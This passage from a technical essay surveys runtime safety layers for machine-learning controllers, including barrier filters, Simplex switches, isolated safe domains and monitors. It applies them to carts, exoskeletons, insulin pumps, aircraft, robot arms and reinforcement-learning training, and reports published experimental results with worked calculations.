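If the model requests an acceleration of 1 m/s², a fixed cap of 1.5 m/s² would allow it. So would a monitor that checked only the present state, since *h* is positive. But in the next 0.1 seconds the cart would travel 0.205 metres and reach 2.1 m/s. It would then have 1.695 metres left and need 0.42 + 1.1025 + 0.2 = 1.7225 metres, so the request breaks the stopping condition by nearly 3 centimetres.

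If the control layer braked at that point, the cart would still stop about 17 centimetres short of the obstacle, having used up part of its margin. After a second cycle at the same acceleration, it would be moving at 2.2 m/s with 1.48 metres left. Stopping would then take 1.65 metres, even without a margin, so the cart could not avoid hitting the obstacle.

A filter looks for the largest acceleration *a* that leaves *h* at zero or above. After one cycle the speed is 2 + 0.1*a* and the distance is 1.7 − 0.005*a*. Substituting these into *h* ≥ 0 and simplifying gives

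*a*² + 50*a* − 40 ≤ 0,

so *a* can be at most −25 + √665, or about 0.79 m/s². The filter sends that instead of 1. Because *h* falls steadily throughout the cycle, checking it at the end also covers the moments in between.

A Simplex switch applies the same check to the request, which fails, so the switch transfers control to the backup, which brakes. The cart rolls 0.4 metres during the delay and another metre while braking, and stops half a metre from the obstacle.

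| Command for this cycle | Speed after 0.1 s (m/s) | Distance left (m) | Distance needed (m) | To spare (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 1 m/s² (the request) | 2.10 | 1.695 | 1.723 | −0.028 |
| Accelerate at 0.79 m/s² (filter) | 2.08 | 1.696 | 1.696 | 0 |
| Hold speed | 2.00 | 1.700 | 1.600 | 0.100 |
| Brake (switch) | 2.00 | 1.700 | 1.400 | 0.300 |

After one cycle of braking, the cart has not slowed down, but it needs only 1.4 metres to stop because half the brake's delay has already passed. If the software restarted the full delay in every cycle, it would calculate a margin of 0.1 metres after the first cycle and −0.1 metres after the second. The negative margin would be a false alarm, because the cart was going to stop with room to spare.

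The filter's command is allowed but makes the ride rough. It lets the cart speed up until there is no distance to spare, so the only acceptable command in the next cycle is to brake. *α* is meant to prevent this by limiting how quickly the distance to spare shrinks. The makers could require that it fall by no more than half in each cycle, from 0.3 to 0.15 metres. Even holding speed would then be too fast, and the filter would have to slow the cart by about 0.4 m/s² straight away. That would work only if the motor could slow the cart without waiting for the brake, so a smoother ride might depend on the choice of motor.

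### Handing over to a backup

Under a Simplex switch, the model has complete control until its request fails the check, when a backup controller takes over. It is debatable whether this gives the model more freedom than a filter does. The filter reduced the cart model's command by only 0.21 m/s², while the switch replaced the command entirely. With a switch, the makers can test one complete backup controller in advance, without having to consider every possible blend of the model's command and a correction. They also need a rule for returning control to the model.

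Nesti and colleagues built a switch between two controllers for a pole that a motor keeps balanced upright. The state consists of two angles and their speeds. The team used an ellipsoid to approximate the region of states from which a simple backup controller can recover the pole. The ellipsoid gives an "instability index" that is 0 when the pole is balanced and 1 at the edge of the region. The backup takes over when the index reaches 1 and returns control only when it falls below 0.1. If the thresholds were the same, the controllers might alternate many times a second.

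The monitor built by Nesti and colleagues checks the present state but not the predicted one. They acknowledge that a guarantee requires checking the predicted state too, but they left that check out because computing time was short and their region was conservative. They say the problem this could cause never occurred in their experiments. On the cart, the same omission would have let through the request for 1 m/s².

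*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) does include the prediction. A microgrid is a small electricity network with its own sources, here solar panels, a diesel generator and a battery. The voltage from the solar panels' inverter has to stay within 3 percent of 0.48 kilovolts, and a neural network controls it. The backup is a droop controller from an earlier design of the same microgrid. It uses a conventional rule that corrects the output in proportion to the error.

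The team first proved that the backup is safe using a barrier certificate, which is like a control barrier function except that the inequality has to hold for one particular controller. Their software found the certificates automatically, as polynomials with 41 to 92 terms. Wherever *h* is positive, the backup can take over and keep the voltage within its limits.

The switch then has to work out, every 3.2 milliseconds, whether the network's next command would lead out of that region. Calculating every state the grid could reach would be slow. Damare and colleagues instead estimate *h* one cycle ahead with a Taylor expansion, which adds up its present value, its rate of change multiplied by the time step, and further terms for how that rate itself is changing. They subtract *λ*, an upper bound on the error of the estimate, and switch to the backup if

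*ĥ* − *λ* ≤ 0,

where *ĥ* is the estimate. The bound holds only within a certain range of states, so the switch also acts if the grid could leave that range during the cycle. Damare and colleagues prove that a system that follows this rule and starts in a recoverable state stays safe, provided that their equations describe it correctly.

All their results come from a detailed real-time simulator. To find out whether the switch acts too early, the team replaced the network with a dummy controller that steadily raised the voltage. Over 100 runs, the switch acted after 127.4 cycles on average, and without it the voltage would have passed the limit after 130.2. The rule therefore cut the dummy's time in control by only about three cycles, or 9 milliseconds. However, the dummy needed about 0.4 seconds to break the limit, and a controller that failed abruptly would be a harder test of how early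 the rule acts.

The network also brought the voltage to its target faster than the backup did, which is a reason to use it. In the simplest arrangement of the grid it took 67.5 milliseconds on average, against 102.3 for the backup. In the most complex one it took 81.1 milliseconds, against 115.7. The switch never acted in these runs.

To make the switch act, the team searched for inputs that would cause the network to issue a dangerous command. Starting from 100,000 states, they found eight, six and five such inputs for the three arrangements of the grid. All of them led to a violation of the voltage limit when the network ran alone, and none did with the switch in place. Faults this rare could easily go unnoticed in a few hundred ordinary runs, and so could a broken switch, because nothing would have triggered it. Anyone who relies on a Simplex design therefore has to trigger the switch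 deliberately to test it.

Damare and colleagues used a rule of thumb that returns control to the network when *h* is large enough to stay positive for another two to four cycles at its present rate of change. The backup stayed in control for 7 to 19 cycles on average. A poor return rule can't make the system unsafe, since the forward check applies again immediately, but it can leave the better controller unused.

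The switching rule passes the deletion test because it uses the grid's equations, the droop controller and the voltage limit, but nothing about the network. The team did train the network around the rule, with a large penalty for any command that would trigger the switch. They also used Neural Simplex, which continues retraining the network after each switch. A different network could replace this one without a new proof, though it might trigger the switch more often.

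The proof depends on the equations. Damare and colleagues compared theirs with the simulator and found that the voltages differed by 0.04 to 0.12 percent on average. In the arrangement they used for the dummy controller, the largest difference was about 0.0004 kilovolts, and the switch acted 0.0023 kilovolts below the limit, a margin about six times as large. That is reassuring but not a guarantee, since the largest difference in 100 runs may not be the largest possible. A later article on the same design, *A Barrier Certificate-Based Simplex Architecture for Systems With Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2025), extends the method to approximate equations with a known bound on their error, and to machines whose equations change between modes, as a battery's do between charging and discharging. The switch still has to measure the state correctly, which is a separate problem.

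### Keeping the model's software away from the motors

A filter or switch is itself a program, and it can't protect anyone if a crash in the model's software stops it too. Neural networks typically run on Linux with large libraries from many outside developers. The networks' response times vary, and attackers have many ways into the software. If the safety layer shares that environment, the model could cause harm without sending a dangerous command, by filling the memory or by occupying the processor when the safety layer needs to run.

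Nesti and colleagues run the neural network in one execution domain and the monitor and backup controller in another, called the safe domain. Both domains are on one chip, but each has its own operating system, processor cores and memory. A hypervisor, a layer of software that runs directly on the hardware beneath both operating systems, keeps the domains separate. Only the safe domain can command the motors.

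On the balancing pole, the safe domain reads the angles and writes the state to a channel that both domains can access. A program in the Linux domain reads the state, runs the network and writes a proposed motor command to a second channel. The safe domain decides whether to use the proposal and drives the motor itself. Malicious software that took over the Linux domain could write any number to the second channel, but the safe domain's monitor would still have to accept that number before it could affect the motor.

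The arrangement also covers cases where the network crashes or runs late. Every 2 milliseconds the monitor checks whether the second channel contains a fresh message, and if it doesn't, the backup takes over. Without this check, the control layer might keep applying the last command it received, even if the pole had since started leaning the other way.

Timing can be tight. In 10,000 measurements, the longest round trip from the safe domain to the network took 3.976 milliseconds, and the control loop allows 4. Longer trips may be possible. However, a late output would only trigger the backup, so performance should get worse but the pole should stay up.

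The team simulated an attack on the rover by doubling the network's speed commands through an outside connection, so the commands could reach 2 m/s. The rover began to weave, but the control layer kept its speed within each zone's cap, and it reached the end of the corridor without an emergency stop. In another run, someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, and the control layer triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond cycle.

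The attack tested the speed caps more than the isolation. The team had built the connection into the network's program for the attack, and nobody tried to break out of the Linux domain. Nesti and colleagues say the attack may not count as a proper cyber-attack. Three of them have financial ties to Accelerat, the company that makes the hypervisor, so an independent attempt to break through it would provide better evidence than another demonstration.

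Dividing the rover's computer into domains limited the hardware each could use. The team had to assign each network and USB port to one domain, and the safe domain needed two of the four processor cores. That domain ran a reduced version of Ubuntu Linux with ROS 2, a widely used set of robot software, which Nesti and colleagues say sometimes behaved unexpectedly. This is much larger and more complex than the small program Sha had in mind. The hypervisor keeps the learned model's faults out of the safe domain but doesn't protect against faults already inside it.

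Both domains also share a chip and a power supply. If either fails, the monitor and the backup controller stop along with the network, and the device's behavior then depends on what the actuators do without a command. Software cannot determine this, so the makers of the knee orthosis had to decide it when they chose the damper's default setting.

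## The case for choosing the model first and adding a wrapper

A filter or a switch can stop a model from hurting people, but it can't make the model perform its task well. A knee orthosis with excellent torque limits is still useless if no model can detect when the wearer wants to stand up. Engineers who choose the model first want to find out whether such a model exists before they pay for dampers and load sensors, because the project can't continue without one.

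There are other reasons to choose the model first. Many of a learned model's failures appear only when it runs, so a team that writes its checks beforehand has to guess what to check for. A list of operating modes drawn up early may exclude the behaviour that would have helped the user most. Some teams can't choose the order, because they start from a large pretrained model that another company built and they can't afford to retrain.

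None of this requires the model to have the last word, since the wrapper can still overrule it at run time.

### An exoskeleton without modes

The exosuit that picks one of three gains has no gain for ramps. In March 2024, Aaron Young's laboratory at Georgia Tech presented a hip exoskeleton that doesn't choose from a fixed list. Young says in the university's account that the wearer doesn't "have to press buttons to switch between modes". The device also doesn't need a classifier to identify the activity.

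Instead, a network estimates the joint moment, which is the turning force the wearer's muscles produce at the joint, and the motor adds a fraction of it. *Effects of Assistance Delay on Joint Mechanics and Energetics* (2026) describes another hip exoskeleton whose controller multiplies the estimate by a scaling factor, delays it, smooths it and sends the result to the motor. With a factor of 0.2, an estimated 60 N·m becomes 12 N·m of help. The formula works without a mode because a wearer who climbs a ramp produces a larger moment and so gets more help.

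*Task-agnostic exoskeleton control via biological joint moment estimation* (Molinaro, Scherpereel and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to the hip and knee together. Its controller reduced the wearer's effort by 5.3 to 19.7 percent, depending on the activity, compared with wearing the device without torque. It also outperformed a best-case controller that classified the activity first. This result is the most direct evidence that relying on a list of modes can reduce performance.

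Until recently, a team could hardly choose such a model before building the device, because each new exoskeleton needed its own training data. Georgia Tech's *Real-World Helper Exoskeletons Just Got Closer to Reality* reports a method, published in November 2025, that turns existing recordings of human movement into a controller for a new device. Young gives the example of a startup that develops four versions of its exoskeleton and no longer needs to collect a large dataset for each. Young's group, the EPIC Lab, reports that the method cut energy use by 9.5 to 14.6 percent in eight wearers.

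*A Unified Kinematic Representation Enables Reusable Biological Joint Moment Estimation* (2026) goes further and trains an estimator only on public data. The estimator's inputs are joint angles and their rates of change, which many devices can measure. It scored 0.79 on data from a hip exoskeleton and 0.62 on data from a knee exoskeleton, on a scale where 1 is a perfect estimate and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The typical error on the hip device was 0.17 N·m per kilogram of body weight, or about 12 N·m for a 70 kg wearer. At a scaling factor of 0.2, the motor's torque would be off by 2.4 N·m.

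Typical errors are a poor guide to the worst ones. On very dynamic movements outside the training data, the controller from Molinaro and colleagues scored as low as 0.24, although its torque was mostly in the right direction. Troha (2026) reports that a roadmap Young co-wrote for this kind of control still lists safety as an unsolved problem.

Removing the modes also made the device harder to test. Engineers can try every wrong choice from a short list, but a continuous torque can be wrong in too many ways to try them all. The work is good evidence against fixing a list of modes early, but it isn't evidence against fixing limits early. The 2026 hip exoskeleton caps its torque command at 18 N·m to stay within what its motor can deliver, and its makers could have set that cap before they had a network.

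### What a wrapper can check

Makers who have chosen their model can put checks at several points around it. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts these checks by what each one examines. Its example is a network that finds the runway in a camera image during landing.

An operational-design-domain monitor checks whether the system is operating in the stated conditions. For the runway network, it takes the aircraft's position and attitude from other sensors and rejects the image if, for example, the aircraft is more than 3 nautical miles out or banked by more than 10 degrees. Engineers can write and verify such rules with ordinary methods.

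An out-of-distribution monitor compares the input with the training data. Dario and colleagues measure four properties of the training images (brightness, saturation, amount of detail and number of edges) and record the usual range of each. At run time, an image with any property outside its range counts as unfamiliar. More elaborate monitors calculate a single score for how unusual the input is and compare it with a threshold.

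The third kind, the out-of-model-scope monitor, looks for signs that the network itself is failing. It can examine the values inside the network, the confidence attached to an answer, or disagreement among several networks given the same input. It can also check that the output is consistent. For example, a runway shouldn't disappear from one image and reappear in the next. Dario and colleagues record the values in the last layer before the output whenever the network is right during training, and draw boxes around them. They then reject any later detection whose values fall outside every box.

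The three give different results under the deletion test. The rule about bank angle still applies if the network is deleted, the brightness ranges depend on the network's training data, and the boxes mean nothing without that particular network.

An alarm from any of these monitors is useful only if the device has something safe to do next. It can discard the model's answer and wait for the next one, hand over to a backup controller, reduce its power, or ask a person. A landing aircraft that discards too many images in a row has to find the runway some other way or abandon the approach.

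### Three monitors on one runway detector

Dario and colleagues tested their monitors on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the network had not been trained on. The network got 20.2 percent of them wrong under a strict rule that counted a detection as correct only if its box overlapped the true one by at least 70 percent. The last column of the table is calculated from the published figures.

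| Monitors in use | Wrong and accepted | Correct but rejected | Share of accepted images that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0 | 20.2% |
| Operational design domain | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Out-of-distribution | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors caught nearly half of the errors but rejected about 41 percent of all images, and three-quarters of the rejected images were fine. The error rate among the images that got through fell only from 20.2 to 17.7 percent. In this test, the out-of-distribution monitor did barely better than rejecting the same number of images at random, while the monitor of the network's internal values caught errors at roughly twice the random rate.

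The ranking changed when the team corrupted the images. Under the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6 percent of them. The out-of-distribution monitor rejected every image and so caught every error, while the monitor of internal values caught only about 6 percent of the errors, perhaps because the noise also distorted the values it relies on. But the out-of-distribution monitor rejected almost every image under the mildest noise too, even though the network had classified two-thirds of the images correctly.

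These monitors were deliberately simple, and an aircraft takes many images during a landing, so it can tolerate losing some. Still, Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors reject too many inputs to be deployed in safety-critical systems. This is a serious concern for anyone who plans to choose a model first and make it safe with monitors afterwards.

### Switching off on unfamiliar movements

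An ankle exoskeleton has a more convenient fallback than an aircraft because it can stop assisting and leave the ankle free to move. In *Uncertainty-Aware Ankle Exoskeleton Control*, Tourk, Galoaa and colleagues (2025) added a monitor that turns off the assistance when the wearer does something the controller wasn't trained for.

The monitor consists of seven networks, all trained to estimate how far each leg has got through its stride. Their estimates should agree on familiar movements but tend to scatter on unfamiliar ones, because nothing in training has pushed them towards the same answer there. The score is the variance of the seven estimates, averaged over the two legs. For example, with three networks, estimates of 0.48, 0.50 and 0.52 have a variance of about 0.0003, while estimates of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 have a variance of about 0.11.

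Tourk and colleagues trained the networks on nine people walking and jogging on a treadmill. They set the threshold so that 99.5 percent of that data would pass, without using any examples of unfamiliar movement. Not needing those examples matters for a wrapper, because nobody can collect data on everything a wearer might do.

The design had an F1 score (which combines missed detections and false alarms) of 97.7 out of 100 on recordings from three people. The score dropped to 89.2 when one new wearer tested it on an outdoor course with stairs, ramps, benches, kerbs and exercises.

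Most of the loss came from the stairs, where the monitor was right only 58.7 percent of the time. Stairs counted as unfamiliar, but the outdoor steps were flatter and wider than those in the earlier recordings and probably resembled the treadmill's ramps. Tourk and colleagues argue that such mistakes are less dangerous, since help meant for a ramp may still be useful on shallow stairs. The monitor performed better on jumping and on hanging with the feet off the ground, where a push could do more harm. The stairs also support the argument for running a model before writing its checks, because the team had already tested stairs and found the problem only on a different staircase.

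The monitor also had a less visible failure on level ground. The threshold should have interrupted assistance for 0.5 percent of familiar movement, but the monitor misjudged level walking about 7 percent of the time. Tourk and colleagues cite research in which users lost trust when assistance unexpectedly stopped on 2 to 5 percent of steps. The 7 percent figure measures something different, but a wearer might well find this monitor annoying.

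It is also slow, because the networks use a one-second window and a filter that removes brief spikes adds about a quarter of a second. A wearer who steps off a kerb may be back on the ground before the score changes. Letting go suits a device that only assists, but the wearer of the knee orthosis might collapse without support, so that device would need a different response to the same alarm.

### A limiter that relies on a prediction

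Insulin acts slowly, so a limiter that responds only once glucose is low acts too late. Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter*, therefore check doses against a forecast. Their dosing model learns by trial and error on simulated patients. A second network, trained on the same trials, predicts the next glucose value from recent readings and insulin doses.

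Once the predictor's typical error falls below 15 mg/dL, the system starts simulating 30 sequences of doses, each covering the next 30 minutes in six steps. It discards any sequence in which predicted glucose falls too low, then gives the first dose of the best one left. If it has discarded all 30, a conventional formula multiplies the model's dose by a factor that gets smaller when measured glucose is low or falling, and smaller still late at night.

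In a simulator accepted by the US Food and Drug Administration, virtual adult patients spent 72.51 percent of the time in the healthy glucose range of 70 to 180 mg/dL. Huang and colleagues report that this was 2.54 percent more than with a baseline model, with no increase in severe highs or lows.

The limiter's reliability depends on the accuracy of the forecast. Huang and colleagues give the cut-off as 54 mg/dL in some places and 70 in another. If the cut-off is 54 and prediction errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 mg/dL, a dose with a predicted glucose of 60 would pass, but the true value would fall below 54 about a third of the time. Predictions six steps ahead are probably worse, because each builds on the one before.

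Nothing behind the forecast is strict enough to make up for this. The model sends a number *a* between −1 and 1, and the pump delivers

5*e*^(4(*a* − 1)) units a minute.

At *a* = 1 that is 300 units an hour, compared with the OpenAPS cap of 3.2 in the earlier example. The backup formula scales the request without capping it, so if it cut the largest request to a third, the pump would still deliver 100 units an hour. A fixed cap on the rate would have little downside here and would work even when the predictor is wrong.

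### What one monitor can achieve

The dosing model and its predictor learn from the same simulated patients. If those patients never exercise after a meal, both networks may be wrong about a real patient who does. A calculation with invented figures illustrates how much this shared gap matters.

Suppose a model makes one wrong decision in 1,000. A monitor catches 95 percent of the wrong decisions and also raises an alarm on 2 percent of the correct ones. In a million decisions, the model makes 1,000 errors. The monitor catches 950 and misses 50, so the remaining error rate is 1 in 20,000.

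The other 999,000 decisions are correct, and 2 percent of them, or 19,980, set off a false alarm. Of the 20,930 alarms, 950 are real, which is about 4.5 percent. Even at a false-alarm rate of 2 percent, false alarms outnumber real ones by 21 to 1 because correct decisions are so much more common than wrong ones.

Now suppose the monitor tends to fail on the same inputs as the model, so it catches only half of the errors. It misses 500, and the remaining error rate rises to 1 in 2,000.

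| | Monitor catches 95% | Monitor catches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Errors missed per million decisions | 50 | 500 |
| Remaining error rate | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Alarms per million decisions | 20,930 | 20,480 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 4.5% | 2.4% |

For a device that makes one decision a second, the average time between missed errors falls from five and a half hours to 33 minutes. The number of alarms hardly changes, so neither the user nor the maker would notice from it that the protection had become ten times worse. To detect the change, the maker would have to feed the device known errors and count how many the monitor catches. The test should include errors that weren't used to design the monitor, or it will tend to leave out the kinds of errors the monitor misses.

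Even 50 percent may be too high, since the monitor of the runway detector's internal values caught about 20 percent of the errors on ordinary images.

A second monitor helps only to the extent that it catches errors the first one misses. If each monitor catches 95 percent of errors and their misses are unrelated, adding the second lowers the rate of uncaught errors from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 400,000. If they always miss the same errors, the rate stays at 1 in 20,000. Either way, the second monitor can add false alarms.

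### Safety from two controllers that nobody has verified

The calculation applies to monitors that estimate whether a model is wrong. A wrapper can instead check what state a command would put the device in. The usual Simplex design does this, but it needs a backup controller that engineers have proved safe, and that proof may not be feasible for a complicated machine. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes that requirement, so a team can also use an existing controller as the backup.

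Each cycle, the main controller proposes one command. The backup controller then proposes a plan that starts with that command and ends where the machine can stay safe indefinitely. A decision module simulates the whole plan. If the plan passes, the module stores it and sends its first command to the machine. If the plan fails, or the check takes too long, the module continues with the last plan that passed.

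In the earlier example, the cart's plan might be to accelerate at 1 m/s² for one cycle and then brake. The simulation would show the cart stopping about 17 centimetres from the obstacle, less than the required 20, so the module would reject the plan and follow the stored one. The makers don't need to prove that the backup always brakes in time, because if a faulty backup proposed to brake half a second late, that plan would fail the simulation too.

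The safety proof works as it does for a filter, except that the last approved plan replaces the brake. The proof holds even if both controllers are wrong. A bad backup only means that the main controller's commands are used less often.

Mehmood and colleagues demonstrated the design on simulated F-16s that fly towards each other across a circle. The main controller steers every aircraft straight for the opposite side. The backup consists of neural networks from a collision-avoidance system meant for encounters between two aircraft. When the networks alone controlled three aircraft, two of the aircraft came within 175 feet of each other, where anything under 500 feet counts as a near collision. When the decision module enforced a separation of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet with three aircraft and 1,500.5 feet with fifteen. The fifteen aircraft ended up circling as if at a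 roundabout, although nobody had programmed them to do so.

The module also interfered less than the original system. The networks alone kept four aircraft 5,342 feet apart, far more than necessary, while the decision module let them pass 1,600 feet apart on straighter paths. A 2025 journal version, *The black-box simplex architecture for runtime assurance of multi-agent CPS*, adds a way to blend the two controllers' commands, so the aircraft lose less performance when the backup is needed.

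All this depends on the simulation being accurate and fast. On a laptop, it ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. If the laptop simulated fifteen aircraft one after another, it would cover only about seven seconds of flight in the two seconds between decisions, but the aircraft need nearly a minute to reach the middle of the circle. Parallel processors could help. A late check doesn't compromise safety, but it prevents the main controller from acting for that interval.

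Engineers have accurate equations for an F-16 but none as accurate for what a person wearing an exoskeleton will do next. Black-Box Simplex therefore strongly supports choosing the controllers first when the makers already understand the machine. But its decision module contains only the machine's equations and the definition of safety, so the makers could equally well write it before choosing either controller.

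### Filters on pretrained robots

Vision-language-action models are large networks that take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on top of the cabinet", and output movements for a robot arm. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that retraining such a model for safety costs too much and makes safety only one goal among several. Its system, AEGIS, leaves the model unchanged and corrects the model's movements with a control barrier function.

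The correction takes only about a third of a millisecond. Locating the obstacles is harder, because the filter needs their positions and the robot model doesn't provide them. AEGIS uses a second large model to identify the one object most likely to get in the way, and a detector to find it in the image. Depth cameras capture the object as a cloud of points in space. AEGIS discards the 20 percent of points farthest from the centre, because they are often errors, and fits an ellipsoid around the rest. The filter then keeps the robot's hand, also modelled as an ellipsoid, away from the obstacle.

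In 1,600 simulated attempts at household tasks, the unfiltered model avoided every collision in 17.1 percent of attempts. AEGIS, a filter that needed no retraining, raised this to 68.9 percent. Task completion also rose from 57.8 to 67.5 percent, because a robot that avoids collisions has fewer problems later. When the arm could move but not rotate its hand, collision-free attempts rose from 18.7 to 77.9 percent.

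Collisions still occurred in almost a third of the attempts with AEGIS, despite a mathematical proof that the hand can't hit the obstacle. The proof assumes that AEGIS has picked the right object and that the ellipsoid encloses all of it. Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions mainly to errors in picking or enclosing the object, and some to other parts of the arm, which the filter doesn't protect. The safety layer now depends on a second learned model and doesn't catch that model's errors.

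The filter can also push the robot model into unfamiliar situations. To avoid an obstacle, it may lift the arm to a height that is rare in the training data, where the model behaves erratically and fails to finish the task. This may be why AEGIS completed only 46.3 percent of the longest tasks, while the unfiltered model completed 54.3 percent. *Learning from Runtime Feedback through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) instead uses the filter only to record the corrections it would have made, retrains the model on those records, and then runs the robot without the filter. This avoids the conflict between filter and model but removes the hard limit at run time.

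The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes a way to combine fast and slow checks. A geometric filter like the one in AEGIS corrects each movement, while larger models run about once a second to monitor the task and translate instructions into formal rules. The slow checks can cover hazards that the filter misses, such as pouring water over a socket, but a robot arm can move far in the second between them.

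Carmakers face the same problem with end-to-end driving models, which turn camera images directly into a path. When NVIDIA introduced its Alpamayo driving models in January 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, described a car that also carries a conventional driving program. An evaluator lets the learned model drive when it rates the model as able to handle the situation, and otherwise hands over to the conventional program. This is a Simplex switch based on confidence, so its safety depends on how often the evaluator's confidence is high when the model is wrong.

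### From advice to control

Google's data centres are an older example of adding constraints to a model that had already proved useful. In 2016, Google and its subsidiary DeepMind reported that a learned model had cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40 percent. At the time, the model recommended settings and human operators decided whether to apply them.

By 2018 the model was controlling the equipment itself. DeepMind's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* describes the checks that were added. Every five minutes, the system discards actions in which it has low confidence and compares the rest with limits set by the operators. The data centre's local control system then checks the chosen action against its own limits. Operators can end the model's control at any time, and the older automatic rules then take over. DeepMind deliberately kept the model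 within a narrower range than it might have, which reduced the energy savings, but it still reported average savings of about 30 percent.

While the model only gave advice, the operators could see its mistakes before any of them affected a pump or a fan. A medical device maker could similarly run a dosing model alongside the existing treatment and compare its recommendations with what clinicians do. This is probably the best way to learn how a model fails without exposing anyone to the failures, although it can't show how the patient would have responded to doses the clinicians didn't give.

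Google also had advantages that few device makers share. A data centre warms up over minutes, and its operators knew which temperatures were acceptable. Google already had a working control system, so although it chose its model before adding the new checks, it didn't have to invent a fallback.

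## The case for designing both together, and what it gains

A safety layer written without the model in mind can be much stricter than the device needs. In *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), a verified safety layer stopped a simulated car in nine runs out of ten because of an obstacle parked in the next lane. The car was in no danger, but the layer had no information about lanes.

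A model trained without the layer causes the opposite problem, since it repeatedly outputs commands that the layer blocks. The model drives the machine towards a limit, the layer drives it back, and the machine shakes between the two, which engineers call chattering.

Training the model with the layer switched on can reduce chattering, but it can't make a strict layer less strict. Suppose a delivery robot can brake at 2 m/s², but its layer assumes 1 m/s². Four metres from a wall, the layer limits the robot to √8, or about 2.8 m/s, when it could safely travel at 4 m/s. Recovering the difference requires revising the layer, and joint design allows changes to both the layer and the model.

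### Changing one part at a time

If the model and the safety layer change at once, nobody can tell which change helped, and any proof about the layer may stop holding without anyone noticing. A more careful process alternates between them. The makers keep the list of hazards and their definition of unacceptable harm fixed throughout. In each round, they first train the model with the safety layer fixed and running, and record every time the layer intervenes. Then they hold the model fixed, review the record, and decide which part was at fault. If they change the layer, they verify it again before any more training.

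Suppose the makers of the hypothetical knee orthosis find 400 refused requests to change from standing to swinging. In 340 cases, the model made the request a few hundredths of a second before the foot left the ground. The layer correctly refused, so the makers retrain the model. In the other 60, the wearer was dragging a toe, so the load sensor never read zero and the layer kept the knee stiff when the wearer needed it to bend. These refusals are the fault of the layer's rule. The makers might revise it to allow swinging once the load drops below 5 percent of body weight, provided bench tests show that the knee can't buckle under that load.

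The model's requests exposed the problem, but the bench tests justify the new rule, so it passes the deletion test.

Most of the published experiments cover only half of this loop, in which the layer stays fixed and the model adapts.

### Training with the layer switched on

In reinforcement learning, a controller tries commands, receives a numerical reward for the results, and adjusts itself to increase that reward. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues used this method to teach a simulated quadrotor to fly a figure of eight in five seconds. They made the permitted area 5 percent smaller than the figure, so some conflict with the safety filter was unavoidable. The filter looks 20 steps ahead and changes a command if it can't find a safe way to continue.

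The team trained some controllers without the filter, and penalized only some of these for breaking the limits. It trained others with the filter on, reduced their reward according to the size of each correction, and started every attempt from a state in which the filter could keep them safe. The team did five training runs for each method, then tested every controller from 100 starting points, both with the filter on and with it off. The maximum score is 250.

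| Training | Score, filter on | Score, filter off | Training steps that broke a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| Alone, best penalty | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% |
| With filter, weak penalty | 212.6 | 11.2 | 0.23% |
| With filter, medium penalty | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| With filter, strong penalty | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |

With the filter on, the best controller trained with it scored about 7 percent higher than the one trained without the filter or a penalty. It scored only about 2 percent higher than the best penalised controller, a small lead given the spread of about 14 points in each score. Its commands were smoother than the unpenalised controller's, but the penalised controller's were smoother still. Results were similar on a real quadrotor over five flights per controller. The controller trained with the filter scored 316 out of 375, compared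 with 264 for the unpenalised controller and 312 for the penalised one.

So a plain penalty for breaking the limits gave most of the benefit in flight. The filter made a much bigger difference during training, when the controllers without it broke limits in at least two-thirds of their steps. Breaking limits is harmless in a simulator, but it would rule out training on a patient. The filter made each training step about five times slower to compute, although controllers trained with it needed 2.5 times fewer steps to reach a score of 200.

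Even these modest gains may come partly from uneven comparisons. Hamilton and colleagues tried to reproduce earlier studies of safe training and found that the comparisons often favoured the new method, for example by giving it easier starting conditions. Once they corrected for this, almost all of the claimed improvement disappeared. The drone experiment has a similar imbalance, since only the controllers trained with the filter were sure to start from recoverable states. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found that starting from such states improved the score considerably.

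Hamilton and colleagues ran their own, larger experiment, with 880 trained controllers and ten random starts for each method. The controllers balanced a pendulum or docked a spacecraft under a speed limit that tightened as the craft approached. The results below are for docking in two dimensions with a Simplex switch and PPO, a common learning algorithm. The last column is the number of interventions per attempt with the layer on.

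| Training | Docked, layer on | Docked, layer off | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no penalty | 60% | 47% | 269 |
| Alone, penalty for breaking limits | 67% | 68% | 1.0 |
| With layer, no penalty | 85% | 83% | 242 |
| With layer, penalty for interventions | 88% | 89% | 1.1 |
| With layer, learning from corrected commands | 0% | 0% | 371 |

The layer raised the success rate, but a model trained with the layer and no penalty still triggered it in 242 of about 349 steps. The penalty cut this to about one step, whether or not the layer was present in training. This matters for the order of design because a team has to write down the limits before it can penalise the model for breaking them, but it may not need a finished safety layer at that point.

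Results also varied with the algorithm. With SAC, another common algorithm, no method produced controllers that docked in more than 6 percent of attempts at the same task. Across all their experiments, Hamilton and colleagues found that training alone with a penalty was consistently among the best methods when the controllers were tested without the layer.

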